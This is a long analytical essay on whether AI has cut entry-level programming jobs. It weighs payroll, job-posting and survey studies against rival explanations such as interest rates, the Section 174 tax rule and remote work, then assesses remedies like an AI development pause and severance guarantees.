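The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who use records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at companies that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI can do or speed up. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth, along with accountants, receptionists and customer service staff.

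Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three grew by about 10%. The exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the other three, up from a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, though a simple collapse in demand for software or accounting should have reduced their jobs too.

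Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came from reduced hiring, and that young people in the most exposed jobs had become less likely to leave or lose them. This fits the mechanism if companies stop giving beginners' tasks to new people but keep the juniors they have already trained.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers found that employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 25 points. After they adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points, with an interval from 20 points less growth to 1 point more. They think the true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates' employment, in which case the lower estimate is better. But formal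 education mostly teaches knowledge that people have already written down, which AI is good at reproducing, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

The strongest sign that AI itself matters comes from data on how people use it. Anthropic's index of the work people bring to Claude separates automation, in which the user hands over a task, from uses that help someone learn or improve their own work. Young people's employment fell by about 10 percentage points more for each extra standard deviation of automation (a typical difference between occupations), with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The effect was less than half as large at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for older workers. Young people's employment did not fall in the same way where Claude mostly assisted people.

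These categories are rough for programming. Asking Claude to fix a pasted error message counts as automation, while asking it to check a database query counts as assistance, and many programmers do both in the same afternoon.

For the August 2026 revision, the researchers also had an AI model score more than 7,500 job titles on how much the work relies on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals. They found that young people's employment had grown more slowly in the occupations with high scores. This adds little to the case about programmers, because the instructions to the model already listed programming as codified knowledge, and the pattern was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for education.

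### What the payroll study found about software developers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues name software development among the exposed occupations where early-career employment has declined substantially. They chart it separately by age, but their headline figure of 19% covers all the exposed occupations together. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes their estimate, so a slump confined to programming cannot explain the wider decline. Because the estimate depends so little on programmers, it is also weak evidence of how much AI has affected them in particular.

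Young software developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT came out, though the difference later narrowed. In most exposed jobs, young people's base pay moved much like everyone else's. The rise is slightly puzzling, because pay might have been expected to weaken if employers wanted fewer young developers. The researchers suggest that companies may have cut back mainly on lower-paid hires, which would raise the average pay of those who remained. Their data also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay at large technology companies.

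In the West, which includes the Bay Area, employment of young people in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 21%, compared with 7% in the South. Young people's employment in these jobs also fell most, by about 19%, in the group of states with the heaviest use of Claude relative to the size of the workforce. Both results fit the view that AI is responsible, but the West also has a large technology industry, which had other reasons to cut back.

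ADP's customers are not typical of American employers. The sample includes few companies with under ten employees, so it misses many start-ups. The researchers checked their results against the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024 and found a gap of only 2 points between the most and least exposed jobs, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources agreed much more closely within professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. Many programmers work in these industries, so the payroll results may be more reliable for them than for young workers in general. However, the survey estimate has a margin of error of 14 points either way.

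### Comparing workers inside the same company

A company may hire fewer young programmers because the whole company is in trouble. Suppose one loses a big customer and cuts hiring by 10% for most jobs. In jobs exposed to AI, such as programming, it goes from hiring 100 juniors a year to 80. It would have cut 10 of those 20 jobs anyway, in line with its other cuts, so AI might explain only the other 10. Someone who looked only at the exposed jobs might blame AI for all 20.

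They are only candidates because the comparison removes just the factors that affect the whole company equally. If the company had hired too many programmers in 2021 and was now correcting that mistake, the extra 10 points would still include the correction. The method can also remove too much. If AI had led the company to hire fewer people of every kind, the estimate would leave out that part of its effect.

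Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this kind of comparison using the number of people employed. By June 2026, young people's employment had fallen about 7% in the most exposed fifth of jobs and about 11% in the second most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed jobs in the same company. Chance alone would produce gaps this large about 3% of the time in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

The result for the most exposed jobs has weakened since the study first appeared. In August 2025 the researchers reported a fall of about 11% in a sample limited to companies that employed more young people. The same limits now give a fall of about 5%, which could easily be chance. The change came after they improved how they matched job titles to exposure scores, filled in missing occupations and added newer data. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up.

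This is a problem for the argument about programmers, who belong to the most exposed fifth. If AI exposure were driving the decline, that group should have had the largest fall, but the comparison that does most to rule out company-wide trouble gives its weaker result there.

### Companies that adopted AI

To find companies that had set out to use generative AI, Hosseini and Lichtinger combined LinkedIn profiles with almost 200 million job advertisements from about 281,000 American companies. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for somebody to build generative AI into its operations. They first searched the advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and then used a language model to pick out the genuine cases. By March 2025 they had found 10,433 adopters, which were 3.7% of the companies but had 16% of the employees.

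Junior employment followed similar paths at adopters and other companies until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other companies. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to.

The adopters might have been doing badly for some other reason, and they did advertise fewer jobs overall. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compared juniors with seniors inside the same company, which removes the effect of any shock that hits both groups equally. They also allowed for separate junior and senior trends in each industry. The fall was again about 9% after six quarters.

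They also lined companies up by the date of their first AI job advertisement. Junior employment at adopters did not differ significantly from that at other companies in the two years before the advertisement, but was 8% lower two years after it. The losses were concentrated in the junior jobs most exposed to AI. Between late 2022 and early 2025, these jobs shrank by about 7% at adopters relative to less exposed junior jobs, after adjusting for the same difference at other companies.

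As in the payroll data, most of the decline came from reduced hiring. Adopters each hired on average about four fewer juniors per quarter than if they had followed the other companies, with a margin of error of less than half a person. The paper describes this as a reduction of about 80%, but it seems to divide by the average for all companies, most of which are much smaller. Adopters hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so a reduction of about 25% is more realistic. That also fits better with the fall in employment. Adopters had about 225 juniors each and, after allowing for fewer departures, lost about three per quarter, or roughly 8% over six quarters.

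The study also has some direct evidence that tasks are disappearing from junior jobs. In a sample of 355,000 advertisements from 1,000 companies, adopters became less likely to list AI-exposed tasks in junior jobs, but not in senior ones. The difference between junior and senior jobs was of borderline statistical significance. There was no sign of senior tasks moving into junior jobs, which is the only change in the model that would help beginners.

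Graduates of middle-ranking universities saw the largest falls, while those from the most and least prestigious universities saw smaller ones. This suggests that a shortage of first jobs does not always hit graduates harder the less selective their university was.

It is unclear how far these results apply to programmers. The main results cover juniors in every occupation, and an algorithm assigned the seniority levels, so a junior is not necessarily a recent graduate. The researchers also left out about 800 of the largest employers, presumably including companies such as Google and Amazon, but got similar results with those employers included. More than half of the adopters are in information or professional services, so programmers are probably well represented.

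### The problem of timing

Junior employment at companies that adopted AI began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out. At the time, AI systems solved fewer than one in twenty problems on the software engineering tests that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. They could suggest a few lines of code but could not reliably take over a junior programmer's assignments.

Hosseini and Lichtinger argue that companies acted on what they expected AI to do. A company that thinks it will need fewer juniors in two years can avoid later layoffs by hiring fewer now. Mentions of AI on companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, and several large employers said publicly that AI had changed their hiring plans. But the researchers could not test whether expectations caused the fall.

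If they are right, AI could have reduced hiring before it could do the work, and some employers may have overestimated what it would be able to do. The fall might then have been temporary, but the shortfall in the payroll data has kept growing as coding agents have improved. That would be expected if AI were replacing beginners' work, although other long-term changes could produce the same trend.

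### Studies using other data

Hosseini and Lichtinger report that Crane and Soto (2026) used a national household survey to compare coders' employment before and after ChatGPT's release. Employment growth was about three percentage points lower afterwards, even after accounting for trends in the industries where coders work. This is some of the best evidence that employment has weakened in programming itself, not just in the technology companies that employ many programmers. But the study covers coders of all ages, so it does not show that beginners were affected most.

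Lodefalk (2026) and three co-authors studied Sweden using job advertisements and official employment registers. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Employment of people over 50 rose slightly. The Swedish estimate is close to the American within-company figure for the most exposed jobs. Because Sweden has different labour laws and a different technology industry, this similarity makes a purely American cause less likely.

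A Census Bureau working paper by Tucker (2026) found broadly similar patterns by age and industry in American government records, and a fall in early-career hiring. Another study, of California unemployment insurance claims, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. In the payroll study, by contrast, young workers were affected only through reduced hiring. Several other studies have found little or no effect.

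### More output from fewer hours

Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, makes a related argument using figures for the whole information sector. Slashdot's *As AI Transforms Silicon Valley, Some Tech Workers Face Evaporating Financial Security*, which excerpts a July 2026 Washington Post article, reports his main finding that hours worked in the sector have dipped since 2022, while its output has grown by about 8% a year, more than three times as fast as the American economy. Levanon described the new reality for white-collar and technology work as "output up, headcount flat or down".

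At that rate, output would have grown by about 30% between 2022 and the middle of 2026, with slightly less work going into it. The case that AI is a main cause depends on this growth, because otherwise companies could have cut junior hiring simply because they were producing less. The growth also suggests that rising demand won't necessarily preserve junior jobs. In the invented team of ten, 30% more output would raise the hours needed from 232 to about 300, still only enough work for seven or eight juniors.

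But output per hour can rise without AI. Once a company has written a program, it can sell more copies or subscriptions with little extra work. A company that hired too many people in 2021 can also lay some off without producing less. The information sector includes film, broadcasting and publishing, and many programmers work outside it, for example in banks or hospitals. Levanon's figures also combine workers of all ages, so they cannot show whether the missing hours would have gone to beginners.

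### Why nobody can identify the people affected

None of this research is based on an experiment that randomly assigned AI to companies. Companies chose whether to adopt it, and those that did were already larger and employed a higher proportion of senior staff. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen summarize the payroll study in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). On whether AI is causing the changes, they write, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." They argue that it may well be playing a meaningful role, which is a weaker claim than that it is a main cause.

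The studies also compare groups, so they do not give a national total of lost jobs. A junior rejected by an adopter may find work at another company. Even if AI caused the whole 9% fall at adopters and nobody found work elsewhere, it would have removed at most about 1.5% of the junior jobs in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample, because adopters have only 16% of the employees. The effect could be larger if many other companies use AI without advertising for someone to introduce it.

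An individual graduate can learn even less from these averages. Suppose 200 people apply for programming jobs, and AI has cut the number of jobs from 100 to 81. Employers turn down 119 applicants, 100 of whom would have been turned down anyway. The other 19 would have been hired if not for AI, but neither the applicants nor the employers could tell who they are.

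## The case that other causes explain most of the fall

Job postings for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, found this in 238 million American job advertisements, using the same exposure scores as the Stanford payroll study. They think the most plausible explanation for young workers' difficulties is the steep rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Other possible causes include the end of a hiring boom, a change in tax law and the spread of remote work, all of which also came before ChatGPT.

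Iscenko and Curto Millet work for Google, which sells AI and was a target of both July protests. But economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who have no such stake, found much the same pattern.

### The timing argument

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, used a different exposure score, based partly on what people use Claude for. The bank's economists found that advertisements for exposed occupations were already falling relative to those for other occupations before 2022. The decline did not speed up after ChatGPT came out, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. If AI were gradually taking over the work, the gap should have kept growing. The economists concluded that AI may have contributed to the hiring slowdown but was not the main cause.

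Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each occupational group and state were to be claiming benefits. This risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in AI-exposed work, such as computing, than in less exposed work, such as construction. That advantage shrank quickly from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed groups, the risk rose before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off.

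Many new graduates cannot claim unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage, and this shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. Recent classes were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a wider slump in graduate hiring.

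California is a partial exception. Unemployment risk in computing jobs rose there and in Washington state after ChatGPT's release, and Frank and colleagues accept that they cannot use timing alone to rule out a contribution from AI in those states. But California's records have many gaps.

The early tools were also poorly suited to replacing staff. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers in the payroll study had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies until that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

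In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen conceded part of this argument. When they accounted for company-wide changes, the decline in jobs exposed to AI became significant only in 2024, and they think earlier declines were probably due at least partly to other causes. The two sides therefore disagree less about 2022 and 2023 than about the years since. The early start is good evidence that something other than AI began the fall, but it does not explain why junior hiring has stayed low for four years.

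### The end of the hiring boom

Technology companies hired far more people than usual during the pandemic. At the 12 companies in SignalFire's latest estimate, a return from the 2022 peak to the 2019 level would have cut hiring by 39%, about seven-tenths of the fall since the peak. Most of the fall in total hiring since 2022 could therefore be the end of the boom.

The rest could be a correction, since a company with too many staff may hire fewer people than normal until enough have left. But this should not take four years. If 10% of staff are surplus and 10% leave each year, a hiring freeze removes the surplus in about a year, and hiring at half the normal rate removes it in about two.

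The boom does not explain well why beginners fared especially badly. New graduates' share of hires at the 12 companies is about half what it was in 2019, before the boom began. In the payroll data, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers by November 2022, and later fell below it.

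### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates hurt software companies because those companies pay programmers now to build products that may earn money years later. A million dollars due in five years is worth about $951,000 today at an interest rate of 1%, but about $747,000 at 6%.

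Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be sensitive to interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Job postings for exposed occupations also fell more sharply in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

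When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their statistical model, unemployment risk in exposed occupations seemed to rise sharply after ChatGPT's release. The apparent effect disappeared once they allowed rates to affect exposed and less exposed occupations differently. This is a strong reason not to treat ChatGPT's release as the start of AI's effect. It is weaker evidence that interest rates were responsible, because rates rose steeply only once in the period, and any other lasting change that began in 2022 could fit the data about as well.

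Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reply that jobs exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but little exposed to AI. When they divided occupations into those more and less sensitive to rates, young people's employment in the most AI-exposed jobs fell by more than average in both halves.

Both sides rely on research by the economist Gregor Zens and two co-authors. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rising interest rates do most harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But that research dates from 2020, and the tasks that were easy to automate then are not necessarily the ones language models do well. The Stanford comparison also has a weakness, because the data on rate sensitivity use broad occupational groups and do not separate young workers from the rest.

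### The tax rule

Before the 2022 tax year, American companies could deduct a programmer's whole salary from their taxable income in the year they paid it. Section 174 of the tax code then required them to spread the deduction for software development over five years, or 15 years for work done abroad.

Suppose a start-up earned $1 million and spent all of it on programmers in the United States. Under the old rule it had no profit to tax. Under the new rule it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because the five-year period began halfway through the tax year. At the 21% corporate rate it owed $189,000 in tax, although it had no money left. It could deduct the rest of the salaries later, so the rule was hardest on young companies short of cash.

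Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025, starting with that tax year. Frank and colleagues list the 2022 change as a possible cause of the slump, but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. The rule treated senior and junior pay the same, so it does not explain why companies kept hiring experienced engineers. Early-stage start-ups should have been among the worst affected, yet in 2025 they hired slightly more engineers than in 2019, and far fewer new graduates.

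### Hiring abroad and the supply of graduates

Companies that learned to manage remote staff during the pandemic could also hire cheaper programmers in other countries, but there is little evidence that this has replaced American graduates on a large scale. Job postings in India were 84% above their pre-pandemic level in July 2026, according to IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026), which used data from Indeed. But technology hiring had weakened there too, and postings for IT infrastructure, operations and support had fallen by 24%. These figures don't rule out a move of junior programming jobs to India, because the 24% fall was in other kinds of jobs and companies can also hire through contractors.

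American universities more than doubled the annual number of computer science bachelor's degrees they awarded in the decade to 2022. Enrolment in the subject has declined since then, according to Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026). But the 2025 and 2026 graduates who were looking for work at the time of the July protests would normally have enrolled in 2021 or 2022, near the peak.

A larger supply of graduates helps explain why each opening attracts more applicants and why unemployment among computer science graduates is high, but not why companies hire fewer new graduates. If anything, a surplus should make new programmers cheaper and easier to recruit.

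### Remote work

Remote work, unlike interest rates or the tax rule, gives companies a specific reason to avoid beginners. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais argue in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) that managers find it harder to train new employees remotely, so companies with scattered teams prefer experienced workers. They estimate that remote work explains 64% of the recent increase in unemployment among young college graduates.

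That increase was small. Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.7% between 2022 and 2025, a fifth higher than before the pandemic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points of the rise of about 0.6 points.

The researchers found that exposure to AI did not explain why unemployment rates diverged between 2022 and 2024. Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) reported that Harrington emphasised this could change. In data for summer 2026, Fairlie and Wu again found some evidence of a link between graduate unemployment and the availability of remote work. But remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap in the Stanford payroll data remains after accounting for it.

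### How a hiring slowdown shrinks the youngest group

The number of young workers can fall much faster than the number of older ones even if companies cut hiring at every level. Older age groups gain members as people get older, while the youngest group depends almost entirely on new hires. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For a year, employers hire nobody and lay nobody off. The 25-year-olds turn 26, and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter while the other groups stay the same size.

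By the same arithmetic, a gap can widen for years after a single fall in hiring. Suppose everyone joins an occupation at 22, and hiring falls by 20% in spring 2022 and stays at the lower level.

| Spring | Workers aged 22 to 25 (2022 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 |
| 2023 | 95 |
| 2024 | 90 |
| 2025 | 85 |
| 2026 | 80 |
| 2027 | 80 |

The shortfall in the payroll study was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, close to the figures in this invented example. The match depends partly on the choice of 20%, and real programmers start at different ages. But the example shows that the gap could have widened without AI's effect growing stronger. A steady effect would also fit the New York Fed's finding that the gap in job postings stopped growing after 2023.

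But in the example hiring never recovers, and a brief shock in 2022 would not have this effect. Something must have held down the hiring of young people in exposed jobs, relative to other young people, for four years.

Ageing also affects only the number of people employed, not the number hired. SignalFire's counts of hires have fallen much further for new graduates than for experienced staff. The difference is smaller in the economy as a whole. In LinkedIn data that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite, entry-level hiring was 23% below its pre-pandemic level in July 2025, compared with 18% for all hiring.

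The Google economists and the New York Fed both found that junior and senior job postings in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since 2022. This seems to contradict SignalFire's data, but both can be accurate because some companies advertised junior jobs and then gave them to experienced engineers.

### Studies that found little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the share of American workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations most at risk should be losing workers. Writing for Brookings about the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the lab's researchers described the labour market as broadly stable. According to a later Brookings review, these shares had changed at a similar pace after commercial computers arrived in the 1980s and the commercial internet in the 1990s.

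Yale's later updates have not changed this result. Data up to March 2026 showed no significant AI-related change in the mix of occupations or in how long people from AI-exposed jobs stayed unemployed (Rogelberg, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, 2026). The lab's 14 October analysis found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

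The occupational mix would not show a shift from junior to senior programmers, because it counts programmers the same way regardless of age. Young programmers are also a tiny part of the workforce. In a country with 160 million workers, including 200,000 young programmers, total employment would fall by 0.025% if a fifth of the young programmers lost their jobs.

The Danish evidence is harder to reconcile with the AI explanation, because it records who actually used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official employment records in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours, for individual workers or for whole workplaces, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Employers had reorganised tasks, however, and some people who used AI had moved into better-paid occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet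 note that early-career employment did decline in Denmark, but the comparison in the earlier version of Humlum and Vestergaard's study indicated that AI was not the cause.

The 2026 version therefore confirms the earlier null result, but only up to about the end of 2024, before coding agents could do much of a junior programmer's job. A 2% limit on losses across a whole workplace also allows for larger losses among beginners. If beginners work 10% of the hours, losing a fifth of them would reduce total hours by only 2%. The separate finding on early-career workers makes such losses less likely in Denmark, at least for those two years.

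An overall figure can hide a loss among young workers. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), an American study, found that total employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 1.9%, which is not significantly different from zero. But workers under 30 make up about a quarter of employment in these occupations, and the decline among them was large enough to produce a fall of about this size by itself.

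The same study counts against the AI explanation for programmers in particular. It found the losses among young people in office support and customer service, rather than in the technical occupations where AI's abilities had advanced most. But the data included only two quarters in which AI agents were in use, and the decline was largest in the most recent periods.

*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs' economists found a visible effect of AI on jobs, but one "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". They also found that unemployment among early-career tech workers had risen above the rate for the tech industry as a whole. This is compatible with Yale's null result, but a slump in graduate hiring unrelated to AI would produce the same pattern.

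### AI-washing

Some companies blame AI for job cuts they made for other reasons, a practice called AI-washing. According to Rogelberg, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing" and "some real displacement", but he did not know how much of each. He expected AI's real impact on jobs to become noticeable in the next few years. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, thinks companies have used AI to cover for shrinking margins and revenue after misjudging cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions. The Brookings review suggests that a chief executive would rather credit AI for a hiring freeze than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic.

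*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. As of June, the bank's model estimated that AI was reducing net employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. A count of layoffs and an estimate of net job losses measure different things, so neither figure can be used to confirm the other.

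The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies far too much from month to month to track what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total. In October it recorded 1,265, about one-thirtieth as many. AI's ability to replace people did not fall that much in five months. A few large announcements, or a change in what investors wanted to hear, could have produced the swing.

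Goldman's count can also understate AI's effect. Like other layoff counts, it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, as Lichtenberg notes. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. An employer worried about bad publicity might also avoid mentioning AI.

In a survey of thousands of senior executives in four countries, published in February 2026, nearly 90% said AI had not affected employment over the previous three years. Their answers call for the same caution, because few of them could know how many beginners their company would have hired without AI.

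Companies may also cut jobs to pay for AI that does not do the work of the people they cut. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, argued in April that money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the people in them. Companies' capital spending on AI worldwide is more than $1 trillion in 2026. If a company buys computer chips instead of hiring a graduate, the graduate has in a sense lost a job to AI, but that loss would not show up in a study of which tasks AI can do.

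### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If high borrowing costs were the main problem, junior hiring should recover as they fall. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024 and had reversed about a third of the rise by the end of 2025. American software job postings have partly recovered since early 2025, but mostly for senior roles. In October, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) contrasted this recovery with a 20% fall in young developers' employment. So far the evidence fits interest rates as a cause of the general slump, but not as the reason beginners have fared worse. But rates are still well above their 2021 level, and employment recovers more slowly than hiring. The tax deduction also returned in 2025, which makes the effect of cheaper borrowing hard to isolate.

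AI-exposed occupations have recently recovered more strongly than others, according to CFi.CN's *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026), a Chinese summary of Indeed's research. Indeed economist Guillermo Gallacher thinks exposure to AI may be starting to correlate with more job postings rather than fewer. If this continues, it will be hard to argue that AI is reducing demand for programmers in general. The argument about beginners would remain unsettled unless junior postings, and then junior hires, also recovered.

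If remote work is why companies hire fewer beginners, they should hire more of them as teams return to the office. In November 2026, Rachitsky reported that remote work in the tech job market was at a record low, while demand for engineers had stalled. This is weak evidence against the remote-work explanation, because the figures do not separate juniors from other engineers.

The Stanford researchers plan to update their payroll results every month, which will help test the ageing explanation. If hiring fell once in 2022 and has stayed at the lower level, the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 should stop widening after about four years, as in the table. If the gap keeps widening through 2027, hiring must have fallen further, and a cause that is growing stronger, such as better coding agents, becomes more likely.

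The class of 2026 was the first to look for work after coding agents had become widely useful, so Fairlie and Wu compared graduates' unemployment that summer with the previous four summers. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, which added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate. Even with these graduates included, they found no significant increase. This is evidence against a sudden, general collapse in graduate employment, but it is weak evidence about programmers, who are a small share of graduates.

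Frank and colleagues argue that a decisive test needs records that link individual workers to their employers' actual use of AI. Researchers could then compare companies that faced the same interest rates and tax rules but used AI to different degrees. The Harvard study of companies that advertised for someone to introduce AI comes closest to such a test. But Frank and colleagues point out that even in that study, junior employment as a whole had begun to level off relative to senior employment by mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released.

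A recession might also provide evidence. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Goldman expects the present market, in which companies neither hire nor fire many people, to last another year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A fall in junior hiring during a recession would prove little, because young workers suffer in most downturns. The evidence would be stronger if companies' output and senior hiring then recovered but junior hiring did not.

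## What would help someone looking for a first programming job

People who finish a computer science degree usually need a job within months. Which remedies could help them depends on why entry-level hiring has fallen. Slowing AI can only save openings that AI would otherwise remove, while paying companies to hire beginners could work even if the fall is mostly due to interest rates or remote work.

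### A conditional pause

A pause would do most to protect junior jobs that AI cannot do yet but soon might. Suppose employers in one region used to offer 1,000 first programming jobs a year, and today's coding tools have already eliminated 200 of them. Another 100 will disappear as slower employers adopt the same tools, and stronger models would eliminate 300 more. A pause would save only those last 300, leaving graduates with 700 openings a year instead of 400.

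If Jack Clark is right that businesses need decades to absorb current models, slower employers could keep finding junior tasks to give to existing agents long after a pause began.

A pause might help sooner by changing what employers expect. The Harvard researchers Hosseini and Lichtinger argued that some companies cut junior hiring in 2023 because of what they thought AI would soon be able to do. A company that expected no better coding agents for three years would have more reason to spend the first year training a beginner. But it would have to believe that the pause would last. The marchers' pledge has no start date or length, so an employer could hardly have planned its 2027 graduate hiring around it.

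Supporters of a pause can reply that slower change gives everyone more time to adapt. In the post that Sloan quoted, the Anthropic Institute wanted that option partly so that "societal structures" could keep up with the technology. For new programmers, those structures include degree courses and company training schemes. Universities could teach students to direct and check coding agents, and employers could work out what a junior should do when an agent writes most of the code. Both changes take years and are harder to make when the tools change every few months.

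This is a good argument for students who are still early in their degrees, but it applies much less to the class of 2026, whose courses are over. The extra time would help only if somebody used it, and a promise by AI companies' chief executives would not oblige universities or employers to change anything.

A pause in developing more capable models could also reduce hiring at AI companies, which have been a rare source of growth in Bay Area tech employment. This would probably have little direct effect on beginners, since these companies mostly compete for experienced specialists.

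### Protection against layoffs

The Google petition would help new programmers from their first day at the company. Guaranteed severance matters most to people without savings, and an international graduate in a first job could need the option of taking it as paid leave.

Fewer layoffs would also mean fewer experienced engineers applying for the same openings as beginners. KQED cited a TechCrunch report that Google had let go between 1,500 and 3,000 engineers in 2026. But the petition might not reduce the competition much, because engineers who take buyouts may also look for other jobs.

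The protections would not directly help people whom Google has never hired, and could make it harder for them to get in. An employer deciding whether to hire somebody considers what it would cost to end the job later. If dismissal becomes more expensive, companies dismiss fewer people in bad years but hire more cautiously in good ones. Total employment can rise or fall as a result, but a job seeker depends on hiring and gains nothing when somebody else keeps a job. Beginners are especially vulnerable because employers know little about how well they work, and a company will take more chances on unproven people if dismissing a bad hire costs little.

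Researchers have found this effect in some places but not in others. *Who Benefits from Labor Market Regulations?* (Montenegro and Pagés, 2004) found that stricter job security rules in Chile between 1960 and 1998 reduced employment among young and unskilled workers, while older and skilled workers benefited. *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) found that employment fell by 0.8% to 1.7% in US states where courts let workers sue over an employer's implied promise of job security. Two other kinds of ruling on unfair dismissal had no clear effect. *Employment Protection Legislation and the Youth Labour Market* (Noelke, 2016) compared countries and found no robust evidence that strict dismissal rules harm young people's job prospects.

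All three studies concern laws that cover a whole state or country, so they are only a rough guide to one company's severance policy. Severance may also do less harm than other protections, for a reason Lazear (1990) explained in *Job Security Provisions and Employment*. The company pays severance to the worker, so the two can in principle offset it with a slightly lower starting salary. They cannot do this with legal fees, which go to neither of them. But real salaries are less flexible than the theory assumes, and Lazear's comparison of 22 countries linked higher severance pay to lower employment.

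A severance guarantee would cost Google little per new hire. In January 2023 the company offered laid-off American staff at least 16 weeks' salary, plus two weeks for each additional year of service. For a Carnegie Mellon graduate earning the typical starting salary of $140,000, 16 weeks' pay is about $43,000. If Google expected a 5% chance of laying that person off in a given year, the expected cost would be about $2,150, or 1.5% of salary. Google already pays severance, so the guarantee would add only the difference between the 2023 terms and what it would have paid anyway, which is unlikely to decide whether it hires someone.

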